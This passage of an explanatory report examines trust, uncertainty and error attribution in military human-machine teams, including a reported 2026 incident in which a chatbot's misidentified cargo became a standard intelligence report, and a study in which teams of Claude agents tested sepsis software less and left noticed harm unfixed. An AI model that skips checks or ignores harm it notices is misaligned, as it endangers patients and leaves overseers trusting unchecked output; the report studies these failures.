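The analyst can add at most u to the score of any answer. In the second case, even an analyst who was completely sure the answer was truck could only produce a tie at 0.50. If the classifier puts all its belief on one wrong answer, the analyst can overturn it only when u is above 0.5. When u is 0.25 or less, the classifier doesn't query the analyst. The analyst therefore cannot correct the classifier's most confident mistakes, although catching these is one of the main reasons to have an analyst.

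The cap makes sense if the analyst contributes only background knowledge, such as the fact that nine in ten vehicles on this road are trucks. Good evidence about a particular vehicle should then outweigh that knowledge. But an analyst who has looked at the photograph also has evidence about that vehicle. Suppose the classifier and the analyst are both well calibrated, their errors are independent, and cars and trucks are equally common. In the second case, the classifier alone would be 65% sure of car (0.50 + 0.5 × 0.3). Combining this with the analyst's 90% for truck by Bayes' rule gives an 83% chance of a truck, compared with 47% under the simulation's rule.

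Jøsang argues that no single method of combining opinions suits every situation. Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence of independent witnesses. Averaging fusion is for people who have all judged the same evidence, such as jurors, because having more jurors doesn't add evidence. If the analyst becomes a second source, with beliefs of 0.63 for truck and 0.07 for car and an uncertainty of 0.3, both methods change the result in the second case to truck, with a probability of roughly 57%. Averaging fits better when the analyst and the classifier see the same photograph.

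The simulation also gives the analyst no way to express uncertainty separately. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025), by contrast, treats each human annotator's label as an opinion with its own uncertainty. With that format, an analyst who could barely make out the object would have less influence than one who recognised it immediately.

One reason to limit the analyst's role is that consulting the analyst costs ten times as much per image as using the classifier. Wan and colleagues give an example in which the classifier succeeds in two of three detection cycles at a total cost of 0.3, while the analyst succeeds in all three at a cost of 3. With weights of 0.7 for success and 0.3 for cost, the classifier scores 0.38 and the analyst scores −0.2, so the team should use the classifier. The analyst would score higher only if success had a weight above about 0.89. A commander deciding on a strike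 could reasonably choose a weight that high.

The limit on consultation leaves a gap in the trust rule. The command centre is supposed to compare the classifier's label with the analyst's, but Wan and colleagues don't explain where the analyst's label comes from when the classifier has not consulted the analyst. If the comparison covers only uncertain images, the scores reflect only the hardest cases. In those cases, the analyst's prior has already influenced the classifier's final answer, which makes agreement more likely.

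### What the classifier's uncertainty measures

The cap on the analyst's influence is only as reliable as the classifier's estimate of u, which is calculated with evidential deep learning. This method trains a single neural network to output how much evidence it has for each answer. If u measured a lack of knowledge, it should fall as the network learned from more examples. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that it does not for a wide class of these methods. In their experiments, larger training sets made the networks more accurate but hardly changed their uncertainty estimates.

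The reason is that training pushes the network towards a fixed target, which depends on a setting (λ) that the developers choose. Evidential networks usually replace the 2 in Jøsang's formula with the number of possible answers. For the mathematically simplest methods, an ideally trained network with five object types would then report

u = 5 / (5 + 1/λ)

on every familiar image. With λ = 0.1, u would be 0.33, and the classifier would always consult the analyst. With λ = 0.01, it would be 0.05, and the classifier would consult the analyst only about unfamiliar images. The original version of the method, which Wan and colleagues cite, has no such simple formula, but Shen and colleagues show that it also has a fixed target. The training settings that Wan and colleagues list do not include λ.

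A high u may still be a useful warning, since Shen and colleagues conclude that these methods detect unfamiliar inputs better than they measure uncertainty. It might be a good reason to consult the analyst about a launcher unlike any in the classifier's training data, even if the exact value of u meant little. But the simulation uses the exact value to decide when to consult the analyst and how much the analyst's opinion counts.

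Other methods estimate uncertainty from disagreement between models. Shen and colleagues trained several networks on different samples of the data, then taught one network to imitate the spread of their answers. That network's uncertainty fell as the training data grew, but the method needs more computing power. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, tested whether various models' reported uncertainty matched their actual prediction error. Two methods did well on a standard set of images. Both randomly disable parts of a network and measure how much its answers vary. A team could run a similar test on its own classifier before letting u limit the analyst's influence, although it would need images with known labels.

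### Lowering trust in the less certain source

Subjective logic has a rule for lowering trust after a conflict, which the simulation does not use. In the version from *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015), the loss of trust grows with the distance between the two sources' opinions and with how certain both are. The less certain source loses more trust.

For example, a command centre might start with trust of 0.80 in both the classifier and the analyst. The classifier assigns a belief of 1 to "launcher", while the analyst assigns 0.5 to "no launcher" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. After this conflict, trust falls to 0.76 in the classifier and 0.68 in the analyst. The simulation's rule would instead record one mismatch for each.

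Penalising the less certain source is reasonable if more certain sources tend to be more accurate. If they don't, a cautious analyst can lose more trust than the overconfident classifier that made the mistake.

Jøsang and colleagues simulated pairs of sources to see whether the ones that made larger errors lost more trust. The correlation was 0.33 overall. In pairs where one source was right 90% of the time and the other 10%, it was 0.77 for the bad source and −0.05 for the good one. Conflict within such a pair is therefore good evidence against the bad source but almost useless for judging the good one. A later paper, *Conflict Handling in Time-Dependent Subjective Networks*, extends trust revision to larger groups and takes the majority's view into account. That could help a team identify one faulty robot among several, but not a mistake that most of the robots share.

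### Results of the four simulated schemes

Wan and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each of four schemes. The success rates below come from a test with a moderate attack rate, in which attacks on team members were most likely to succeed.

| Scheme | Shares information and consults the analyst | Uses trust scores | Checks members before acting on a low score | Mission success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
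| Full version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over 80% |
| No checks | Yes | Yes | No | About 60% |
| Scores only | No | Yes | No | About 20% |
| Baseline | No | No | No | About 10% |

In a separate test, the researchers raised the attack rate to its maximum. They report the full version's success rate under heavy attack as about 80% in the abstract, 70% in the results and 60% in the conclusion. The baseline falls below 10% in the results and the conclusion. The abstract's figure, given as eight times the baseline, may come from the test in the table, where the full version succeeded just over 80% of the time and the baseline about 10%. The full version did best in every comparison, but the size of its advantage under the heaviest attack is uncertain.

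The table suggests that trust scores alone achieved little. Adding them to the baseline, along with the power to remove low-scoring members, raised success by about ten percentage points. Sharing information and consulting the analyst added about 40 points, and checking members before acting on a low score added about 20 more. But these features may depend on one another, and no scheme shared information without trust scores. None used a different scoring rule either, so the simulation cannot show whether consensus was a good basis for the scores.

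It also can't show how often the rule harmed innocent members, because the researchers did not report how many of them fell below 0.3. They measured mission success, cost, the share of members under an attacker's control, and the accuracy and completeness of shared information. Without checks, each innocent member who fell below 0.3 would have gone straight out of service, and an analyst would have stayed out for five missions. Some of the benefit of checking may have come from avoiding these removals.

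Wan and colleagues define a mission as successful if the classification is correct, but they also have the command centre confirm success by comparing the classifier's answer with the analyst's. A real command centre without ground truth could only compare the answers, so it would count a mission as successful when the classifier and analyst made the same mistake.

No people took part in the simulation, and the analyst was software, so the results don't show whether a human analyst would change their answers to protect a score or resent losing points for a correct label. A person who knew the rule would have a reason to agree with the classifier.

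The images were also a poor match for the task. Wan and colleagues trained the classifier on 6,000 images from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs often used to test image classifiers. Its ten categories are all vehicles or animals, so it has no category for two of the five target types, people and trees. It also has no sets of photographs showing the same object from different angles, which a realistic test of the rule for comparing robots would need.

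## How trust and unchecked claims pass from one team member to the next

In Wan and colleagues' simulation, each comparison changes the robot's, the classifier's and the analyst's scores together. People in a real team also influence one another by talking, so a commander who has never used a classifier may trust it because an analyst speaks well of it. The analyst also passes on claims, such as "there is a launcher under the tarpaulin". In the main model of how trust spreads, an opinion about a robot weakens with each person it passes through. A claim, however, can seem more certain when it reaches the commander than it did at first.

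### The Trust Inference and Propagation model

In the Beta model, a person's trust in a robot depends only on the successes and failures they have seen. The Trust Inference and Propagation (TIP) model of Guo and colleagues adds indirect experience, which is what a teammate reports. It was partly inspired by online reputation systems, which let a buyer judge a seller they have never dealt with.

When a person hears a teammate's trust rating for a robot, they compare it with their own. If the teammate's rating is lower,

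new β = β + weight × trust in teammate × (own trust − teammate's trust).

If it is higher, the person adds the gap to α in the same way. Each person has one weight for good news and another for bad news.

Suppose an officer in the command centre has α = 7 and β = 3 for a classifier, so mean trust is 0.70. The officer trusts an analyst at 0.8, and the analyst reports trust of 0.4 in the classifier. With a weight of 2, the 0.3 gap between their trust values raises β by 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48, and the officer's trust falls to 7 / 10.48, or about 0.67. The report counts for about half as much as a failure the officer saw in person, which would have lowered trust to 0.64 with a weight of 1. If the officer had trusted the analyst at 0.2, trust in the classifier would have fallen only to 0.69.

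If the analyst gives the same rating after every session, the officer's trust keeps falling toward 0.4, reaching 0.53 after ten reports. The model counts each report whether or not the analyst has learned anything new since the last one.

Agreement also has no effect in the model. If the analyst reports exactly 0.70, neither α nor β changes. But if the analyst reached that view independently, the officer should become more confident in it and therefore slower to revise it later.

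### Fifteen pairs with two drones

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, assigned at random. They had three seconds to judge each of ten locations from four camera views, while the drone highlighted any view in which it detected a threat. A screen then showed how many locations the person and the drone had judged correctly.

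Each person rated the drone they had just used and sent the rating to their teammate. They then rated the teammate and the other drone. The teammate's rating was the only information the procedure gave them about how the other drone had performed in that session.

The TIP model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without indirect experience, the errors were 0.085 and 0.107.

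These figures measure how well the model fits the ratings used to tune it, whereas the Beta model's earlier test involved predicting new ones. The simpler version is the full model with both indirect weights set to zero, so the full version has two more weights to adjust for each person and drone, with only 16 ratings to fit. It would probably have fitted better even if the reports had meant little. The simpler version also cannot change its estimate for a drone after sessions in which the person used the other one, which were about half of the total.

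The experiment is good evidence that people's trust in a drone changes while someone else is using it, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. People might have moved their own ratings towards their teammate's rating simply because they had just seen it on the same scale, and the model could not fit a few participants whose ratings swung up and down.

### Honest reports and a single number

Guo and colleagues assume that teammates report their trust truthfully, which they encouraged by paying bonuses for the pair's performance rather than the individual's. A command team can't always count on honest reports. An attacker who took over the analyst's account could report a trust of 0, which would lower the officer's trust from 0.70 to 0.63 in one step, and could repeat this after every session. In the model, the officer's only protection is to trust the analyst less, and the model takes that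 trust from the officer's own ratings.

The other assumption is that one number can express a person's trust. An analyst who finds the classifier excellent on clear days and hopeless in fog has to report a number in between, and the officer can't recover the two opinions from it.

A single trust score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An analyst might report 0.4 after seeing two correct labels out of five, or 200 out of 500. If the analyst passed on the counts and the officer added them to their own, the officer's trust would fall to 9 / 15 = 0.60 in the first case and 207 / 510 = 0.41 in the second, whereas TIP gives 0.67 in both.

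The simulated search teams of Obi and colleagues lose even more information, because the team's trust in a robot is the plain average of every member's trust in it. Suppose nine of ten people have never worked with a robot and rate it 0.5 by default, and the tenth has watched it fail all day and rates it 0.1. The average is 0.46, so the only informed rating lowers the team's trust by just 0.04.

### Longer chains

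TIP covers one report from one person to another. When an opinion passes through several people, the simplest rule is to multiply the trust at each link. If the commander trusts the officer at 0.8 and the officer trusts the analyst at 0.8, the analyst's opinion reaches the commander with 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its original weight. If trust is 0.8 at every link, the opinion keeps 51% of its weight after three links and 11% after ten.

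A low weight means the commander has little evidence about the classifier, not that the classifier is bad. In subjective logic, the missing 36% should count as uncertainty, because a commander who treated it as disbelief would distrust every distant robot, however well it worked.

Applying TIP at every link makes opinions lose influence much faster, because people report their own updated trust and leave out what they heard. Suppose the commander starts with the same α, β and weight as the officer. The analyst, who thinks the classifier is wrong more often than right, reports a trust of 0.4, which lowers the officer's trust from 0.70 to 0.67. The officer then reports 0.67, and the commander's trust falls only to 0.696. If the analyst had spoken to the commander directly, the commander's trust would have fallen to 0.67.

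Yes-or-no claims behave differently because errors can cancel out. If each person in a chain has a 20% chance of passing on the opposite of what they heard, the claim is still right 80% of the time after one person, 68% after two and 61% after three. It approaches 50%, where the claim tells the commander nothing. The general formula, for n people who each relay a claim correctly with probability p, is

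chance that the claim is still right = (1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ) / 2.

### Several reports with one origin

Discounting gives each report less weight but doesn't show whether two reports have the same origin. Suppose a classifier labels the shape under the tarpaulin "launcher". The analyst tells the commander, a drone crew mentions it in a briefing, and a neighbouring headquarters includes it in a summary. The commander now has three reports of a launcher, and all three come from the same label.

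On the road where 2% of images show a launcher, the classifier's "launcher" label is right about 27% of the time. If three equally good classifiers with independent errors had each labeled the image "launcher", the chance of a launcher would be 99%. The commander in the example should still put the chance at 27%, because the extra reports add no evidence. Counting the label even twice would raise the estimate to 87%.

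Here only the classifier has judged the object, and everyone else has repeated its result, whereas in the common-cause errors discussed earlier, two members each judge the object but share a weakness. The commander can't tell from the content of the reports that they all come from one judgment, because three independent sources might have used the same words. Each report therefore has to identify the original image or label.

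An opinion about a robot can also be counted more than once. Suppose the analyst tells the officer and two colleagues that the classifier deserves a trust level of 0.4, and both colleagues repeat the figure to the officer as their own opinion. If the officer trusts all three people at 0.8, three TIP updates lower the officer's trust in the classifier from 0.70 to 0.62, while a single update would lower it to 0.67.

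TIP limits the damage because a report can move a person's trust no further than the gap between that person's rating and the reporter's. Once the officer's trust has reached 0.4, a hundred more reports of 0.4 don't change it. The drawback is that agreement from a hundred independent observers doesn't change it either.

A claim can also return to the person who first reported it. The analyst passes on an uncertain label, and a day later reads a summary saying that headquarters staff believe there is a launcher on the road. Unless the summary cites the original image, the analyst may take it as confirmation and become more confident in the label.

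### One faulty aid among good ones

A person's trust in one machine can also affect their trust in others, even when no one reports anything. If one robot in a patrol keeps misidentifying trucks, the analyst may begin to doubt the other robots. Psychologists call this system-wide trust. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) contrasts it with component-specific trust, in which a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails loses trust only in the cruise control.

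In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges during a simulated drone flight while doing a tracking task. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. People seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system instead of judging each aid separately.

With only two aids, a faulty one is half of the system, so later experiments added more. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2010 study by Rice and Geels with four gauges and a 2013 study by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark with eight. Loss of trust still spread from the one unreliable aid to the others. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013)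 reports another experiment with eight gauges, in which one aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right. Both false alarms and misses by the faulty aid made people depend less on the seven perfect ones, and false alarms had the larger effect.

These studies concentrate on the trust that good aids lose. But an operator who uses a single estimate for the whole system will also trust the bad aid too much. For example, if seven aids are perfect and one is 70% reliable, their average reliability is about 96%. An operator who applied that figure to all eight would under-trust each good aid by about four percentage points and over-trust the bad one by about 26.

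The effect also appears when people only imagine a failure. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to picture a flight, and told about half of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. This group gave lower trust ratings than those who read about an uneventful flight, both to the masks and to unrelated equipment such as the autopilot and the landing gear. A second survey, of 120 people, had similar results for a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light. The only trait that predicted how far trust spread was how negatively a person felt about failures of automation, which explained about a fifth of the variation. The researchers tested about a dozen traits, so a chance result was likely in any one survey, but this trait was a predictor in both. The surveys measured what people said about imaginary trips, so they are weaker evidence about operators than the gauge experiments.

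Gauges are simpler than robots that move and make their own decisions. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) studied system-wide trust in people supervising several such agents. Their 2023 paper, *Exploring system wide trust prevalence and mitigation strategies with multiple autonomous agents*, also covers ways to reduce the effect.

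System-wide trust is sometimes reasonable. Robots of the same model may run the same software, so a failure in one is evidence about the rest. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 30% chance that a bad update has reached every robot in a patrol. Each robot is right 60% of the time with the bad update and 90% without it, so the officer should expect any one of them to be right 81% of the time. If one robot then makes a mistake, the chance of a bad update rises to 63%, and the officer should lower their trust in a second robot to 71%, even though that robot has made no mistakes. If the second robot then gets its next ten labels right, trust in it should rise to 89%, and it would be a mistake to keep doubting it. In the eight-gauge experiment the seven good aids never made an error, so people who still doubted them after many trials were probably making that mistake.

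### Trust in a member and belief in a claim

Trust in a team member concerns that member's record over many tasks, while belief in a claim concerns a particular object on a particular day. TIP describes only how trust spreads and does not represent claims such as "there is a launcher under the tarpaulin".

People can easily confuse the two when a trusted colleague delivers the claim. Suppose the commander knows from years of working together that an analyst reports honestly and almost never makes a slip. The analyst writes "launcher on the road". If the analyst only passed on the classifier's label, the chance of a launcher is still about 27%, however honest the analyst is. If the analyst examined the image independently and agreed with the classifier, the chance is about 95%, using the accuracies from the earlier example. Because the message is the same in both cases, the commander has to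 know whether the analyst examined the image to judge how likely the claim is to be true.

Trusting the analyst less would make the commander too doubtful about the images the analyst had checked, and probably still too confident about the others.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, a false claim passed unchecked through the US military and nearly led to an armed boarding. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. CNN broke the story that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

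The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's account, the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. That intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, its regional command in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

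Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

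CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that CNN's account doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. The story relies on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions.

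Three Democratic senators have asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), attributes the false report to Special Operations Command Pacific. Ynet reports instead that the Pacific command supplied the original information and an analyst at the parent command wrote the report. The public accounts therefore disagree about where the claim entered the system.

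### What each recipient could see of the source

From the published accounts, we can partly reconstruct what people at each stage could see. The entry for the boarding force is an inference because no account describes its orders.

| Who | What they received | What they could see of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Intelligence about the manifest, then the chatbot's answer | The manifest intelligence, and whatever other sources the chatbot displayed |
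| Readers of the report | A report in the standard format | The conclusion, apparently with no sign that AI had produced it |
| Boarding force | Orders to prepare | Probably only what the report said |
| Officials who looked again | The report and the intelligence behind it | The evidence, and the fact that a chatbot had interpreted it |

Early in the chain, only the analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest intelligence might have exposed the mistake, but it might not have, because the answer drew partly on other databases. Nobody has published how much of that material the analyst could inspect.

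The second use of AI changed only the report's appearance, but that may have mattered as much as the original error. Ynet notes that decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as reliable. They learned to do so from earlier reports, presumably written by human analysts. Suppose 95% of reports written by analysts are right, compared with 60% of those that rely on an unchecked chatbot, and one report in ten is of the second kind. Readers who couldn't tell the two kinds apart would find that about 92% of all reports were right. Their trust in the format would be well calibrated on average, but about 32 points too high for the report about the ship.

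The mixture of sources may also have made the claim look stronger. A finished report can look the same whether open sources and signals intelligence both point to the same cargo or a chatbot read both and drew a conclusion that neither supports alone. In the second case, readers have only the chatbot's judgement, not two pieces of evidence.

A report of something very unlikely should lower trust in its source as well as raise belief in the claim, as in the earlier example of a launcher on a quiet road. Unless readers had other reasons to expect nuclear components on that ship, they should have asked where the claim came from before any aircraft took off.

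Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but no account describes the analyst seeing evidence against the chatbot's answer. The readers can hardly have favoured a machine if they did not know one was involved. They may have trusted a colleague's report, as they would have before chatbots existed. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

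According to Schuler, CNN also found that US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output. A reader in one organisation therefore can't assume that a report from another has passed any particular check.

### AI agents that check less in teams

Nobody outside the military knows whether the people who handled the ship report assumed that someone else had checked it. Social psychologists have studied this assumption since the 1960s as diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in teams of only AI agents.

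In one task, agents wrote software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the software on 100 more, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No software could do both, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, so treating only the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% and sending the other 73 patients home would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

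In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In the others, a manager agent split the job into eight pieces and gave one to each of eight coding agents, which could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the test with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

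In transcripts read by another AI model, teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than a single agent to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. For a team of nine to test less often than a single agent, each member must be much less likely to test than an agent working alone. If a single agent tests 90% of the time, nine agents acting independently would match that rate even if each tested only 23% of the time.

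Across the five models, a single agent's software caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's. The difference fell to 18 points when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the software, to 17 when they also controlled for whether any agent had noticed harm, and to 4 when they added whether any agent had tried to fix it. Agents that noticed harm but didn't try to fix it therefore account for more of the gap than agents that never tested the software.

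This breakdown may overstate how much these behaviours explain. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each team's software performance, which could have influenced how it judged whether the agents had noticed harm or tried to fix it. On a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at three points, so a team's results on one task do not reliably predict its results on another.

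Leaving a problem alone is not always a fault. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and a coding agent that rewrote its colleagues' work without permission could also do damage. The instructions also didn't rank saving lives above saving money. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because it shows what an agent does when it sees the whole task. They did not measure trust, so the results can't show whether agents skipped checks because they expected the others' work to be good.

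Several obvious remedies did not reliably work. Srinivasan and colleagues had a reviewer approve each piece of work before the team could use it, and in some versions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. They also gave the agents a group chat, which helped somewhat with the two most capable models on the sepsis task, but not reliably elsewhere.

Teams did best with both a written statement of the system's safety requirements and a safety lead, a coding agent responsible for the finished product and free to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the document alone. The document seems to have worked by making agents' individual decisions more cautious, as it hardly changed how often they tested the software. In a separate test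 on consulting proposals, teams running on Opus 4.1 also did better with an independent ethics lead.

All of these agents were Claude models, and none worked on intelligence reports. But a chain of people can have the same weakness if each checks only their own part. A reviewer who checked only the ship report's format would have had no reason to reject it. The officials who stopped the boarding re-examined the intelligence itself, and somebody had the authority to call off the operation.

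## Tracing an error to the member that made it

The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship could trace the false claim to a chatbot because they had the intelligence behind the report. Error attribution, or deciding which member or link in a chain caused a wrong result, is often harder. A team may know only that two members conflict, and the error could have come from either of them or from the photograph they both used.

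A team can trace an error the way a doctor diagnoses an illness, by listing the possible causes, estimating how common each is, and working out how likely each would be to produce what the team observed.

### Three possible causes of a conflict

Suppose 5% of the robot's images are so bad that the classifier and the analyst both have to guess between "launcher" and "no launcher". On good images, the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the analyst 5%, and their errors are independent. A conflict can then arise in three ways:

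bad image, opposite guesses: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

good image, only the classifier wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.090

good image, only the analyst wrong: 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.043.

These add up to 0.158. Dividing each by the total gives a 57% chance of a classifier error, a 27% chance of an analyst error and a 16% chance of a bad image.

About 158 conflicts would occur in 1,000 images. The equal-penalty rule in Wan and colleagues' simulation would record 158 mismatches each for the robot, the classifier and the analyst. If the software instead divided each mismatch according to the probability that each member caused it, it would attribute 90 to the classifier, 43 to the analyst and 25 to the robot. These totals would be correct on average, but only if the assumed error rates were right. If the software started with the classifier's and analyst's error rates swapped, it would keep attributing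 the classifier's mistakes to the analyst.

A commander who must act immediately needs to know how often the classifier is wrong in a conflict, whatever the cause. It is wrong in 65% of all conflicts, because people also guess wrong when the image is bad. The technician who maintains the system needs to know the cause, because retraining the classifier won't fix errors caused by a dirty lens.

Bad images also cause most of their harm when the two members agree. Both members are wrong on about 17 of the 1,000 images, and about 12 or 13 of those 17 are bad. A team that investigates only conflicts would attribute 16% of the conflicts to the camera and would not learn that the camera caused 72% of the shared errors.

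### Evidence that narrows down the cause

A second image can show which member was wrong. Suppose another robot photographs the object, and the analyst and the classifier both give the analyst's original answer. If launchers and other objects are equally common and errors on the two images are independent, the chance that the classifier made the original error rises to 87%. The chance that the analyst made it falls to 1%, and the chance that the first image was bad falls only slightly, to 12%. If both members instead give the classifier's original answer, the chance that the analyst made the original error is 74%.

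As in the earlier examples, a "launcher" label is more likely to be wrong where launchers are rare. If only 2% of objects are launchers, the classifier has an 87% chance of being wrong when it says "launcher", and the analyst has a 75% chance of being wrong when the analyst says it.

To test the camera, the robot could photograph a card with known text from the same spot. If the text is legible only when the lens and the weather are good enough, a legible card rules out a bad image. That leaves a 68% chance of a classifier error and a 32% chance of an analyst error.

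Known-answer checks on the classifier can change these figures because they update its estimated error rate. Suppose the 10% estimate came from 20 checks, two of which the classifier failed. If it fails ten of 20 new checks, the estimate rises to 30% and the chance that it caused the conflict rises to 82%. If it passes all 20, the estimate falls to 5%, the same as the analyst's, and the classifier and the analyst each have a 39% chance of having caused the conflict. These checks measure how the classifier usually performs, so they can mislead if the object under the tarpaulin is unlike anything in them.

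Even ground truth may not reveal the cause of an error. If a patrol lifts the tarpaulin and finds that the analyst was right, there is still a 12% chance that the image was bad and the analyst guessed correctly.

### When two members could each have prevented the error

Sometimes several members are wrong, and the team wants to know how much each contributed. The usual method is a counterfactual test of whether the result would have been right if a given member had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same.

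Suppose the command centre strikes only if both an analyst and a drone pilot report a launcher. Both report one, but the object turns out to be a tractor. Either of them could have prevented the strike, so under the test each is fully responsible. If one report had been enough to trigger the strike, neither could have prevented it alone, so under the test neither would be responsible.

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) opens with the story of Suzy and Billy, a familiar example of the second problem in philosophy. Both children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her.

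Theories of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed, handle such cases by allowing other facts to change as well. The analyst's report counts as a cause of the strike because, if the pilot had reported a tractor, the strike would have depended on the analyst. Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a degree of responsibility,

1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make this member's action decisive. The analyst and the pilot each get 1/2 here. If ten members had reported a launcher and any one report was enough for a strike, each would get 1/10.

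The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the blame among the members. To calculate it, analysts suppose that the members' mistakes are corrected one at a time, and they assign the blame to the member whose correction prevents the bad result. They then average over every possible order of corrections. The Banzhaf index, also from game theory, measures how often correcting one member's mistake would change the result, across every combination of corrections to the other members' mistakes.

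These rules can give quite different answers. Suppose the classifier labels a tractor "launcher", and an analyst and an officer both approve the label. The command centre would have called off the strike if the classifier had labelled the tractor correctly, or if both people had objected.

| Rule | Classifier | Analyst | Officer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counterfactual test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
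| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |

The three members can be corrected in six orders. The analyst's correction decides the result in only one of them (officer, analyst, classifier), so the analyst's Shapley value is 1/6. The simple test assigns no blame to either person, although together they could have stopped the strike.

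Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared such rules for teams that make a series of decisions. They showed that the Banzhaf index can assign too much blame, as it does here, and that the Shapley value does not always give members an incentive to perform better. Their method avoids both problems but leaves some blame unassigned.

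Each member of a command team sees only part of the situation. Triantafyllou and Singla (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, applied actual causality to a mathematical model of such teams. They argue that a rule for assigning responsibility should account for how many of the actual causes a member takes part in, and whether members can manipulate their own share of responsibility. For example, an analyst might try to avoid blame by referring every difficult image to an officer.

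The calculation also grows quickly. Three members who each make five yes-or-no decisions could produce 32,768 different histories. The 2023 work that uses the Suzy and Billy story therefore searches for causes with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the most promising branches first.

All these rules require knowing what would have happened otherwise. The table assumes that the analyst would have acted the same way whatever label the classifier gave, which is doubtful. Investigators can only guess how a person would have acted, but they can rerun a software agent.

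### Who&When and its successors

Much of the recent work on attribution concerns teams of language-model agents that browse the web, write code and exchange messages. The standard benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains records of 184 failed tasks, 126 from teams that software assembled and 58 from a team that people designed. For each failure, expert annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

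The benchmark's creators tried three ways of using a language model to find the errors. The model could read the whole record at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly pick which half contained the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives their reported accuracies for naming the step as 25.5% on the automatically assembled teams and 8.8% on the hand-designed one. Always naming the last step would have been right about 12% of the time on the hand-designed team.

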